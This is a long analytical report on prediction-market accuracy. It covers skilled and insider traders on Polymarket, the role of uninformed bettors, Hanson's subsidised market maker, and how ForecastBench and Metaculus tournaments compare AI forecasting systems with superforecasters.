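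Neither problem easily explains why skilled accounts would react first to news, and a preference for favourites would not usually lead someone to buy just before a price rise. The general finding that a minority trades on better information therefore looks sound, but the 3.14 percent figure depends heavily on the test. According to Nechepurenko, who promotes a different method of detecting informed trading, the researchers had not released their code or the list of skilled accounts as of May 2026. Polymarket's trades are public, so others could rerun the analysis with a different benchmark.

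### Whether the few are insiders

A market's accuracy could also come from people with confidential information. Contracts on the eventual winner of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize rose from below 2 percent to well above 70 percent in the hours before the announcement, and the Norwegian Nobel Institute opened an inquiry into a possible leak. If somebody leaked the name, the price was accurate mainly because of that information rather than the size of the crowd or general forecasting skill.

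The skill test cannot find people like this, because an insider may trade only once. Gómez-Cram and colleagues therefore used a separate set of rules. In the April version of their paper, an account looked like an insider's if

- its owner opened it within seven days before an event and stopped trading once the event was resolved
- it traded only in that event, with at least $1,000 in volume and at least $1,000 in profit

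These rules identified 1,950 accounts, with a median profit of $2,758, a mean of $15,013 and a total of about $29 million. crypto.news reports that these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did. The researchers nevertheless concluded that this trading was too concentrated in separate events to explain the whole market's accuracy.

The June revision makes that argument more precise. According to Macey and Enriques, it screens for implausibly good records in markets where insiders are likely, suspicious timing, and purchases made with little regard for price. This reduced the number of likely insider accounts to 967, which produced about 0.2 percent of trading volume and 1.3 percent of profits and appeared in only 6 percent of markets. The average skilled account traded in 78 markets, which is hard to explain by secrets about one company or government.

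Both counts could be too high or too low. Nechepurenko notes that the April rules would also flag a curious newcomer who won one large bet and left, or an experienced trader who opens a new account for each event. Because the rules flagged only accounts that made a profit, those accounts' success in predicting outcomes is not evidence that they had inside information.

On the other hand, an insider who used an old account would escape the April rules, and someone with regular access to secrets could pass the skill test. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) also points out that fast traders can spot a suspicious purchase on the public blockchain and copy it. The copiers would get the credit for moving the price, although the information came from the insider. ACDC estimates that $8 billion of trading was in the riskiest political categories, where the outcome depends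 on a decision by one person or a small group in the military, the executive branch or a central bank.

Trading on inside information does not always move the market price. Before US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, suspicious bets on his removal made about $485,000 from a stake of $38,500. The bettors paid an average price of only 7.4 cents, and Macey and Enriques say the bets had no noticeable effect on the market price. Prosecutors later charged a US Army sergeant who had helped plan the operation with using classified information to trade on Polymarket. The sign-randomization test had classed the three suspicious accounts that the researchers examined as lucky winners. Across the April data, trading by suspected insiders did not significantly reduce pricing errors.

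Insiders therefore probably matter a lot in a few markets and very little in most. They are unlikely to explain why prices are accurate in sports markets, which made up 42 percent of Polymarket's markets, or in markets on cryptocurrency prices. Private information such as injury news can still give someone an advantage in these markets, but it rarely determines the outcome.

### Three percent of a very large crowd

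The researchers' September 2026 seminar abstract, IAQF's *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), credits the market's accuracy to "a minority of persistently skilled traders". The 54,477 accounts classed as skilled are nearly 400 times as many as the 139 superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project's last season, although one person can own several accounts.

Few skilled accounts traded in any one market. If about 54,000 of them each traded in 78 of the 210,322 markets, the average market had about 20. Popular markets must have had far more and obscure ones fewer. So a price may well depend on a couple of dozen informed traders, as supporters of small expert groups would expect, but the platform needed tens of thousands of them to cover all its subjects.

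It is unknown how well people skilled in one subject would forecast in another. Nechepurenko argues that skill means something different in each category, such as following injury news in basketball or tracking large transfers in cryptocurrency. An average of 78 markets could reflect skill across many subjects or in basketball alone. Separate results for sports, politics and cryptocurrency would help settle this.

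The researchers measured shares of price discovery, not how accurate prices would have been without the majority or without the skilled accounts. They found that the majority's trades did not improve prices on balance, but this treats the majority as one group. Some members may have had useful information whose effect on prices was cancelled out by others' mistakes. A slower trader's correct information is also not counted if a faster trader has already moved the price.

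Wan Chu Cheong and Ane Tamayo come closer to scoring a minority separately. According to LeCompte's *Whale Wisdom*, they ranked the traders in 435 markets on company earnings by position size, then compared how well the largest traders and everyone else predicted the results. This avoids choosing people by their profits, but each group still traded at prices the other had helped set.

Macey and Enriques put the crowd's share of trading volume at about 70 percent, which leaves roughly 30 percent for the skilled accounts and others. These shares are uncertain because Allen Sirolly and colleagues estimate that around a quarter of Polymarket's historical volume was wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with partners to make a market look busy. Some of the "crowd" may therefore have had no opinion about the events they traded on. The real bettors among them lost money, and the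 skilled minority profited from those losses.

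## Betting markets: what the uninformed majority contributes

If the losing bettors left Polymarket, its prices might become more accurate because fewer people would push them in the wrong direction, or less accurate because skilled traders would have less to gain from research.

The second prediction goes back to a 1980 argument by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. As *ForesightFlow* (2026) summarises it, prices cannot be perfectly informative if information is costly to acquire. If they were, nobody could profit from acquiring information, so some mispricing has to remain for informed traders to exploit.

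### Why experts need someone to bet against

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company wins a government order, and everyone initially puts the chance at 50 percent. An expert can spend $300 on research that will show whether the true chance is 70 or 30 percent. Casual bettors, who like or dislike the company, are willing to buy or sell 2,000 contracts at 50 cents.

If the research points to 70 percent, the expert buys all 2,000 contracts. Each costs 50 cents and is worth 70 cents on average, so the expected gain is $400, which is $100 more than the research cost. The expert then keeps bidding until the price is close to 70 cents. This improves the price's expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21.

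If only experts could trade, none of them would sell at 50 cents, because they would know that a colleague offering to buy at that price had probably learned something. The researcher could not recover the $300. Even if some experts did trade, one's gain would be another's loss, and the group would be $300 poorer. They would all do better by skipping the research, so the price would stay at 50 cents.

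The casual bettors' losses also limit how many experts can profit. If two experts each spent $300 on the same research and shared the 2,000 contracts, each would earn $200 from the bets and lose $100 overall.

The blog post *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money” as well as “smart money”* says that "the sharks need the minnows to feed on". It cites Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish, who point out that the US bans very few potential prediction markets, yet most of the legal ones do not exist. A shortage of people willing to lose money on subjects other than sport would help explain this.

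The example assumes that experts work only for money. The superforecasters' market in the Good Judgment Project used play money and had no weak traders to profit from, yet it was more accurate than the larger market. Its members apparently did their research out of interest or for status. Money from losing traders should matter most where research is expensive and few people would do it for those reasons.

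### Tennis betting in football years

Comparing large markets with small ones does not show whether size improves accuracy, because badly priced markets attract traders who hope to profit from the errors. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* (Brown and Yang, 2018) addresses this problem using betting on the Queen's Club Championships, a tennis tournament held in London every June. In even-numbered years the tournament clashes with football's World Cup or European Championship, which draws bettors away for reasons unrelated to tennis.

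Brown and Yang used more than 13 million prices from the betting exchange Betfair, recorded every second for 271 matches between 2008 and 2013. In football years, trades were 18 percent less frequent before matches and 15 percent less frequent during them, but the average trade was about the same size. They infer that fewer people were betting, although they could not identify individual bettors.

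They measured forecast error as the absolute difference between the probability implied by the price and the outcome. If a player with an implied 20 percent chance loses, the error is 0.2. They also measured discrimination by calculating how often a randomly chosen winner had a higher price than a randomly chosen loser.

| Measure | Years without football | Football years |
|---|---|---|
| Average error before matches | 0.331 | 0.373 |
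| Average error during matches | 0.298 | 0.345 |
| Winner priced above loser, before matches | 89% | 80% |
| Winner priced above loser, during matches | 91% | 83% |

When the crowd was smaller, the error was 13 percent higher before matches and 16 percent higher during them. This supports the view that participation improves prices, but the smaller crowd's pre-match prices were better calibrated. According to the regressions, a player whose pre-match price implied a 70 percent chance won about 72 percent of the time in football years, when the crowd was smaller, and 78 percent in years without football, when the larger crowd underestimated favourites.

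A better-informed crowd should give favourites higher prices. But the regressions imply that pre-match prices were spread almost equally in both sets of years, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points without football and 24 with it. The main difference was that favourites won more often in the years without football. Three tournaments with few upsets would produce the same result, regardless of who was betting.

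The statistical evidence is also weaker than one would expect from 13 million prices. Brown and Yang calculate their standard errors as if the two players in a match were separate evidence, although one wins whenever the other loses. Counting each match once would raise the standard errors by about 40 percent. The difference in errors before matches would then no longer be statistically significant, but the difference during matches still would be.

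The comparison also covers only six tournaments. Even if all three football years had shown larger errors than the other three, that would happen by luck 1 time in 20, and Brown and Yang acknowledge that 2008 may not fit the pattern. They did check whether the tournaments attracted similar players, and found no significant difference in rankings between the two sets of years.

If the effect is real, its cause is unclear. Brown and Yang suggest that the additional bettors might have brought their own information, or that their money might have encouraged others to do research. Football may also have drawn away skilled bettors, such as those who build statistical models or sit at the court to bet before television viewers see the latest point. In that case the smaller crowd was also less skilled, and the results are weak evidence about casual bettors.

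### When uninformed trades distort prices

Other studies have found that additional trading can make prices less accurate. Paul Tetlock (not Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project) studied the exchange TradeSports in *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2008). Markets with more liquidity, where it was easier to trade without moving the price, were no more accurate than those with less, and were sometimes less accurate. One explanation he gives is that people who post offers underestimate how much others know, so their offers absorb informed trades and slow the price's response to news.

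*When are prediction market prices most informative?* (2018) examines 952,141 trades on Intrade, mostly on US elections. Trading increased around the release of Gallup polls at 1 p.m., and much of the increase came from inexperienced traders. In the next hour, prices understated the chances of favourites more than usual. Prices became more accurate an hour later, when more experienced traders arrived.

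The regression slope that measures this error would be 1 if prices were accurate. It was 1.37 in the hour after a poll's release and 1.24 at other times. But it was already about 1.33 in the two hours before the release, so the poll can explain only a small part of the difference. The trades also covered a small number of elections, so a few surprising results could have changed the slope.

Traders are especially likely to mislead a market when one person has nearly all the relevant information. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied 6,150 markets on the play-money site Manifold where people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would go to the gym three times that week. These events happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points in markets about outside events.

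Other people's trades made the markets overpriced within a day of opening, even when the person concerned never traded. That person's orders later accounted for 38 percent of the price movement toward the correct outcome, compared with 9 percent for the creators of other markets. In the markets about outside events, ordinary traders' first-day trades moved prices toward the rate at which such events usually happen. Traders without special knowledge can therefore improve a price if they have relevant experience.

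Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how markets respond to trades that contain no information. They randomly divided 817 Manifold markets into three groups. They bought enough "yes" shares to raise the price by 5 percentage points in one group, lowered the price by 5 points in another, and did nothing in the third. This created a 10-point gap between the first two groups, which other traders could profit from closing.

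The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. A follow-up in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars gave broadly similar results over a week.

Prices recovered faster in busier markets. Within a week, other traders undid 33 percent of the change in markets with at least the median number of traders, and 17 percent in the rest. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The contrast was clearer when markets were compared by recent trading. The remaining gap was 4.9 points in markets with more trading in the previous 24 hours and 8.1 points in those with less. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37 percent of the change had disappeared after a week.

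The price changes probably lasted for two reasons. Traders may have taken the new price as evidence and revised their own opinions, as they do in Rasooly and Rozzi's model. They also had almost nothing to gain from correcting the price. Each bet in the main experiment cost at most 200 units of play money, which users could turn into a $2 donation to charity. If the original price was right, reversing even the most expensive bet would have earned an expected profit worth about 10 cents.

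*When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) finds that prices in live markets react quickly to important public information. When few people are trading, however, the first reaction is too small, and the price keeps drifting in the same direction.

### Who pays on Kalshi

Every trade on the Kalshi exchange has a maker, who posts an offer, and a taker, who accepts it. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. The average return was −9.6 percent for makers and −31.5 percent for takers after fees, which only takers paid at the time.

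The worst losses were on long shots. Buyers of contracts that cost 10 cents or less lost more than 60 percent of their money on average, and takers bought 57 percent of these contracts. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned an average of 2.6 percent.

Although traders' gains and losses sum to zero before fees, both groups can show such large average losses because the averages count every purchase equally, however little it cost. Suppose a 5-cent contract wins 3 percent of the time. Its buyer loses 40 percent on average, while the person who paid 95 cents for the other side gains about 2 percent. The average of the two returns is −19 percent, but only 2 cents passes from the first buyer to the second on average. The percentages therefore greatly exaggerate how much money takers provide.

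This money doesn't necessarily pay for research. In the model that Bürgi and colleagues use, takers have more extreme beliefs, while makers wait for a better price and risk not getting a trade. *Who Aggregates Information?* argues that makers survive by keeping informed traders away. If makers posted offers close to the current price, someone with fresh news would accept them and the makers would lose money. Makers therefore post less generous offers, which only people with strong opinions will accept.

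In the study's sample of short-term Bitcoin markets on Polymarket, 91 percent of regular makers' profit came from contracts they held until the outcome, which paid off 57 percent of the time. The makers apparently knew no more about Bitcoin than others did, so the losers were paying for a supply of offers, which makes trading easier but adds no information about the event.

More trading also did little to remove Kalshi's bias in favour of long shots. Bürgi and colleagues found that the bias was largest in the 20% of markets with the lowest trading volume, but it did not shrink steadily as volume rose across the other 80%.

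### Paying traders with a subsidy

A market's organiser can pay for information directly instead of relying on losing bettors. Robin Hanson designed the logarithmic market scoring rule, an automated market maker, for this purpose. It offers to trade even when there are no other traders, and its owner accepts a limited loss.

The Good Judgment Project tested this design in its third season by randomly assigning more than 1,300 people either to a market with Hanson's program or to one in which participants traded only with each other. Both groups bet play money on the same 147 questions. Atanasov and colleagues report that the market with the program had a Brier score of 0.211, compared with 0.245 for the other, a reduction of 14 percent (p = 0.024).

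The two markets attracted similar numbers of traders, with medians of 74 and 80 per question. The market without the program did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders, while the two were usually close on the most popular questions. The gap between them was also largest soon after a question opened and nearly disappeared by the end. Both patterns fit the idea that the program helps mainly when there are few other traders. But the evidence on popularity is only a weak correlation, because people chose which questions to trade on.

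For a yes-or-no question with contracts that pay $100, the program sets the price of "yes" at

$100 × e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

where Y and N are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts it has sold, and b determines how much money it takes to move the price. The project set b to 250. At the start, Y and N are both zero and the price is $50. If someone buys 100 "yes" contracts, e^(100/250) is 1.49 and the price rises to 1.49/(1.49 + 1) × $100, or $59.87. The buyer pays about $55 per contract on average, because the price rises during the purchase.

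This formula rewards people who correct the price. With contracts that pay $1, a trader who raises the price from p to p′ gains b × ln(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and loses b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)) dollars if it does not.

If b is 4,000, the expert who could spend $300 to learn that a company's chance was 70 percent would have to buy about 3,390 contracts for $2,043 to raise the price from 50 to 70 cents. The expert would gain $1,346 if the company won the order and lose $2,043 if it didn't. The expected profit is $329, enough to cover the cost of the research even without casual bettors.

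The $329 is the organiser's expected cost. If the price starts at 50 cents, the organiser can lose at most b × ln 2, or $2,773 in this example, however many people trade. A second expert with the same research would find the price already at 70 cents and earn nothing, because the subsidy rewards only information that the price does not yet reflect.

The experiment does not show that this subsidy caused the improvement. The participants played for places on a leaderboard, and they may have benefited mainly from being able to trade immediately instead of waiting for a partner. An automated market maker also does not guarantee accurate prices. Manifold uses one, but in the Manifold markets that Rasooly and Rozzi studied, the rewards were too small to make correcting a price worthwhile.

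With a larger b, traders can earn more from research, but each trade moves the price less. The superforecasters' market used the same program, and its prices were too close to 50 percent. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that a smaller b could address this. The organiser of a small expert market therefore has to balance paying its members well against letting a few trades move the price far enough.

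### Letting only experts trade

In *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, Hanson imagines stock markets following the Good Judgment Project's example. Would-be speculators would first compete with imaginary money, and only the top 2 percent or so could then make trades that influence real prices. Others could still trade shares for ordinary reasons, such as saving for retirement, through slower markets or with a regulator's approval. Hanson thinks this would plausibly make prices more accurate, since it did so in the tournament.

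But he also expects it to remove most of the profits that pay for research, because successful speculators earn most of their money from weaker ones. Without a subsidy, perhaps through automated market makers, the elite would compete for much less money, which would probably reduce accuracy. We can't tell from the tournament how serious this problem is, because its elite traders played for status on questions they could research from public news, while professional investors may spend large sums researching a single company.

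Hanson's other objections concern how the elite would be chosen. Contestants could secretly pay for winning trades, so they would qualify by being rich rather than skilled. The body that certifies speculators might favour certain groups or protect existing members from competition. He worries about this most where market prices would settle official views on law, policy or science, since many people would want to control who could influence those views. Public accuracy scores would make favouritism easier to detect, but somebody would still have to choose the contest questions and the cutoff.

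A reader replied that an open market is needed to find the elite, and suggested removing trading limits so that successful traders gain influence as their winnings grow. This would avoid the need for a certifying body and keep the weaker traders' money in the market. It would also give more influence to people who had just been lucky. In the Good Judgment Project, traders' market earnings in one season only roughly predicted their earnings in the next.

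Secrecy gives companies another reason to restrict access. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, said that one of the company's prediction markets ended partly because its most useful questions were too sensitive. Anyone who could see the prices would have become an insider under securities law.

For public institutions, Hanson recommends letting as many people as possible trade, including foreigners. He is more open to restricting who can trade in a market that a private owner runs for its own use. The owner can replace the losing bettors' money with a subsidy, and has a strong reason to choose traders well because it relies on their forecasts.

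## ForecastBench: AI models against a median of superforecasters

Whether AI forecasts better than humans depends on which humans and how many, because a system can beat a typical person and still lose to a group. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with two crowds, one drawn from the public and one made up of superforecasters. In July 2026 the Institute reported that several systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. But both crowds made their forecasts in July 2024, and the superforecasters' result on each question is the median of only about eight people's forecasts.

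### Questions and scoring

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, set out to prevent AI models from having seen the answers in training. The organisers therefore ask only about events that have not happened yet. They release new questions every two weeks, and half of each round comes from each of two sources:

- **Market questions** come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Forecasters give a single probability.
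- **Dataset questions** come from a program that fills in templates with public statistics. One asked whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature on a later date than on the day of the forecast. Forecasters give a probability for each of up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

ForecastBench has two leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard is for models that have no search or other tools and do not see market prices. The tournament leaderboard allows tools, extra training and combinations of models, and its entrants see each market's price from about ten days before the deadline. The comparison with superforecasters uses the tournament leaderboard.

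A forecaster's overall score is the average of two Brier scores, one for market questions and one for dataset questions, so even a few resolved market questions can count for a lot. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions have the same total weight as their 521 dataset results, a total that counts each date separately.

New AI systems answer different questions from those the superforecasters answered in 2024, so the organisers adjust scores for difficulty. On a market question, they subtract the squared error of the market price on the day of the deadline from the forecaster's squared error. If a forecaster gives an event an 80 percent chance, the market gives it 70 percent, and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market.

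Dataset questions have no market price to subtract, so a statistical model jointly estimates the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster. Suppose the superforecasters beat an old AI model by 0.03 on the 2024 questions, and a new model beats the same old model by 0.03 on later ones. The method would rate the new model and the superforecasters as equal, although they never answered the same question. This comparison works only if the gaps between forecasters stay about the same across question sets.

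Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown scores on the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026) define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50 percent gives an index of 50, a Brier score of 0.09 gives 70, and perfect foresight gives 100. The change does not affect rankings, but the index is less suitable as a target for forecasters because, on a single question, someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely gets the highest expected index by answering 100 percent. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index rewards honest forecasts, then corrected this in an addendum.

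### The two human crowds

Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook and the survey site Prolific. Each person received $10 for a one-hour survey with 20 of the 200 questions, which left about three minutes per question. Each question received an average of 49 answers.

The 39 superforecasters had nine days and received at least $1,000 each. They also started with 20 random questions. About halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts and reasoning, discuss them, and answer more questions. Each question received forecasts from at least three superforecasters, and from eight on average, so the typical superforecaster must have answered about 40 questions.

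The researchers scored each crowd's median forecast. On a question with three forecasters, that is the middle person's answer. The discussion stage may have made individual forecasts more accurate, but it probably also made people's errors more alike.

### From a clear human lead to a near tie

The table shows the first results, from 2024. The AI model in both rows is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the best score with and without market prices.

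| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Best AI model, shown market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Best AI model, not shown market prices | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The superforecasters led on both types of question, and their overall lead was highly significant. The public came second, only 0.001 ahead of the best AI model. It did worse than that model on dataset questions but better on market questions.

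Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the public median had fallen from second place to 22nd by October 2025. The public's forecasts had not changed, but AI models had improved. The drop in rank is a poor measure of how much they improved, because the public's lead had been small and one model can take several places with different prompts, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in 2024 with four of the top ten. Still, the models had overtaken the median forecast of about 49 people, not just the forecast of one typical person.

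OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best model at that point, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and expected AI to catch up in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In March 2026 the best AI systems scored 0.103 and the superforecasters 0.086, and the projected date moved to the spring of 2027.

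The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* four months later. The best AI system was from the company Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability. The superforecasters still ranked first in the Institute's table, which de Neufville (2026) reproduces in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, but their lead over Cassi's system could easily be due to chance. If the two were equally accurate, a lead at least that large would occur 41 percent of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14 and 16 percent.

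These data reveal no clear difference in accuracy between the systems, but there could still be a fairly large one. On market questions, the confidence intervals that Dominus calculates imply that the Brier scores of Cassi's system and the superforecasters would have to differ by about 0.02 to be statistically distinguishable. That is more than the superforecasters' whole estimated advantage over the market price. The Institute itself describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

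The Institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026, but had published no results by early December. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July report as evidence that AI equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

### A human baseline from 2024

The main critic of the comparison is Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the outcome, though its co-founder Philip Tetlock also co-wrote the ForecastBench paper. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that AI systems keep improving while the human side of the comparison is a single set of forecasts from 2024. The Institute agrees that its statistical method for comparing the two becomes less reliable over time.

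One way around the problem would be to run new AI systems on the 2024 questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists one such test. On ForecastBench questions that had already resolved, an AI system scored 0.108 and the superforecaster median was 0.111. The paper does not treat such results as conclusive and calls for more tests on future events. A system that searches the web for information about old questions may find articles written after the outcome was known.

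The market price offers another way to compare the two groups, because each can be measured against it on its own questions. But this assumes that prices were as accurate in 2026 as in 2024. If traders have improved, perhaps by using AI themselves, beating the price by a given margin has become harder, and the benchmark understates AI's progress.

Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little opportunity to update. This is only partly right, because they could discuss their forecasts for about half of the nine days. AI systems also submit just one set of forecasts per round, so neither side could update as news arrived. But the test does leave out frequent updating, which was part of what distinguished superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project.

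Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the company's basic service uses at least 16 superforecasters per question instead of eight. The formula for shared error suggests the larger number matters little. If one superforecaster's error variance is 0.06, going from eight people to 16 lowers the error of their average by less than 0.004, whatever the correlation between them. Proper teamwork could matter more, since it made ordinary forecasters considerably more accurate in the Good Judgment Project.

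### Dataset questions and market questions

AI systems caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions first. The Institute dates this to May 2026, and 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters by July on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only these questions. Early rankings can be unstable. According to Good Judgment, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March, but only one still was in mid-April.

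Dataset questions suit AI because they mostly require looking up a data series and working out how often it has risen or fallen. Good Judgment points out that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a particular city. Developers have also known the question templates and data sources since 2024, so they can build systems for them. The superforecasters were seeing both for the first time.

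The Institute therefore considered it especially important that Cassi's system also passed the superforecasters on market questions, which more often require judgment about unusual events. Good Judgment replied that many market questions are effectively dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Separate scores for questions with and without a long statistical history would be more informative than scores by source.

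The comparison leaves out some harder types of question. In 2024, Karger and colleagues also asked AI models how likely it was that both, neither, or only one of two events would happen. With these questions included, the superforecasters scored 0.076 and the best model 0.130, even though the researchers had calculated the human answers by assuming the two events were unrelated. In November 2026, experts at the Institute told Alexander that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

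### What copying the market price scores

An AI model given a market price can score well by repeating it, without adding any information. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices in its prompts. It gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the market price.

Dominus calculated how well pure copying would do. The scores below use the Brier Index, where higher is better, and cover market questions as of August 2026.

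| Forecast | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| The Institute's own models, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| The Institute's own models, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| The price that forecasters saw, copied exactly | 70.9 |
| The market price on the day of the deadline | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the Institute's models did barely better than answering 50 percent every time. Seeing the price added about 16 points, but on average they would have done better by copying it exactly. These are basic models without search tools, so systems such as Cassi's may depend on the price much less.

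Of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The test uses the price on the day of the deadline, although Dominus describes it as the price the forecasters were shown. The deadline price is about ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the older price. The results are better for AI against the older price, with 69 of the 273 leaderboard entries doing better than they would have by copying it exactly. The newer price is a reasonable standard for systems that can search the web, since they could have looked it up.

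Copying cannot fully explain the top results. Cassi's system beat the newer price by 0.022 in Brier score, and the superforecasters beat the price by 0.017. Both differences are statistically significant without the correction for multiple tests (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because others had singled them out beforehand. That is fair for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's standard from the start. But the Institute singled out Cassi's system because it topped the leaderboard, largely on the same questions, so some of its lead over the price is probably luck.

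The superforecasters saw the market prices too, and some used them. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their advantage over the market price was measured on only 57 questions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.035.

The superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their margin over the market stayed the same. The index includes the average error of market prices across all resolved questions, and that error rose by 37 percent. The rise lowered everyone's index, so it does not explain why Cassi's system moved ahead.

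Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions as further evidence that AI relies on markets. The AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its written reasoning, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. But the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, and the test began with the November 2024 decision, so it covers few outcomes.

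### How the human baseline decides the verdict

The formula for shared error shows how much the comparison depends on the number of people in the baseline. The table uses the same illustrative values as before, an error variance of 0.06 for a superforecaster and 0.09 for an ordinary person, with a correlation of 0.4 between any two people's errors. Suppose an AI model has an expected squared error of 0.040.

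| Human baseline | Expected squared error | Is the model at 0.040 better? |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary person | 0.090 | Yes |
| One superforecaster | 0.060 | Yes |
| Average of 2 superforecasters | 0.042 | Yes, barely |
| Average of 49 ordinary people | 0.037 | No |
| Average of 3 superforecasters | 0.036 | No |
| Average of 8 superforecasters | 0.029 | No |
| Average of 39 superforecasters | 0.025 | No |

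The same model is clearly more accurate than a typical superforecaster, but clearly less accurate than the panel. It is also less accurate than a group of 49 ordinary people. A reporter could truthfully write that it beats superforecasters or that it cannot beat the general public, depending on whether the comparison is with individuals or groups.

ForecastBench's superforecaster panel is closer to the row for eight people than to the row for 39. It could be less accurate than that row suggests because its members saw one another's forecasts. If seeing them raised the correlation between members' errors to 0.6 without making anyone more accurate, the average of eight forecasts would have an error of 0.039, almost the same as the model's. The benchmark also uses medians, which tend to be slightly less accurate than averages when errors follow a bell curve.

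### Comparing like with like

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that the piece compared a single model with the median of a crowd. The commenter suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters.

The fairest way to compare a model with individual superforecasters would be to compare it with each one on the questions that person answered, then average the differences. Picking the best individual afterwards would mostly reward luck, because each answered only about 40 questions. Individual and group comparisons can also give different impressions of the same contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of ten professional forecasters in a Metaculus tournament beat every individual AI bot, while the professionals' team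 and the best bots' team were almost level.

The reader's objection applies to GPT-4.5, a single model, but not to Cassi's system, which already combines several. Combining models may help less than combining people, because models' errors are more alike. When Karger and colleagues tested three models on older questions, the models individually scored 0.178, 0.207 and 0.214. The best method of combining them scored 0.194, slightly better than their average but worse than the best model alone, though the differences were within the margin of error. If models' errors correlate at 0.77, as *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found, eight models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, compared with 2.1 for eight people whose errors correlate at 0.4.

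The superforecasters earned their title in earlier tournaments, so luck on ForecastBench's questions did not affect their selection. But the leading AI system is the best of hundreds of entries on the same questions used to judge it, so luck may have helped it rank first. A fair test would choose AI systems by their scores in earlier rounds, then give them and the superforecasters the same new questions. It would also set in advance how many people answer each question. The Institute's next superforecaster round could be such a test if the Institute names the AI systems before the questions resolve.

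A market price can serve as a common standard for a single model, a single person and a group, provided they all see the same price at the same time. The useful measure is how much each forecast improves on that price. A separate test without prices would show how well each can forecast without the traders' work. The Institute has run its own models with and without prices, but the superforecasters had a price for all 90 of their market questions.

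## Metaculus bot tournaments: professional forecasters against teams of AI bots

Since 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus has run tournaments, now called FutureEval, that compare professional forecasters with AI bots, which research questions and submit probabilities without human help. Unlike ForecastBench, FutureEval gives people and bots the same new questions at the same time. It now compares the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of ten bots. In summer 2026 the two teams' scores were almost identical, but the ten bots were the best of 274, and a team of all 274 did much worse.

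### How the tournaments work

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots took part between January and April 2026, on 297 scored questions. One question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Outside developers, many of them hobbyists, built most of the bots and competed for $50,000. Metaculus ran more than 60 bots of its own, mostly to compare AI models by giving them the same instructions.

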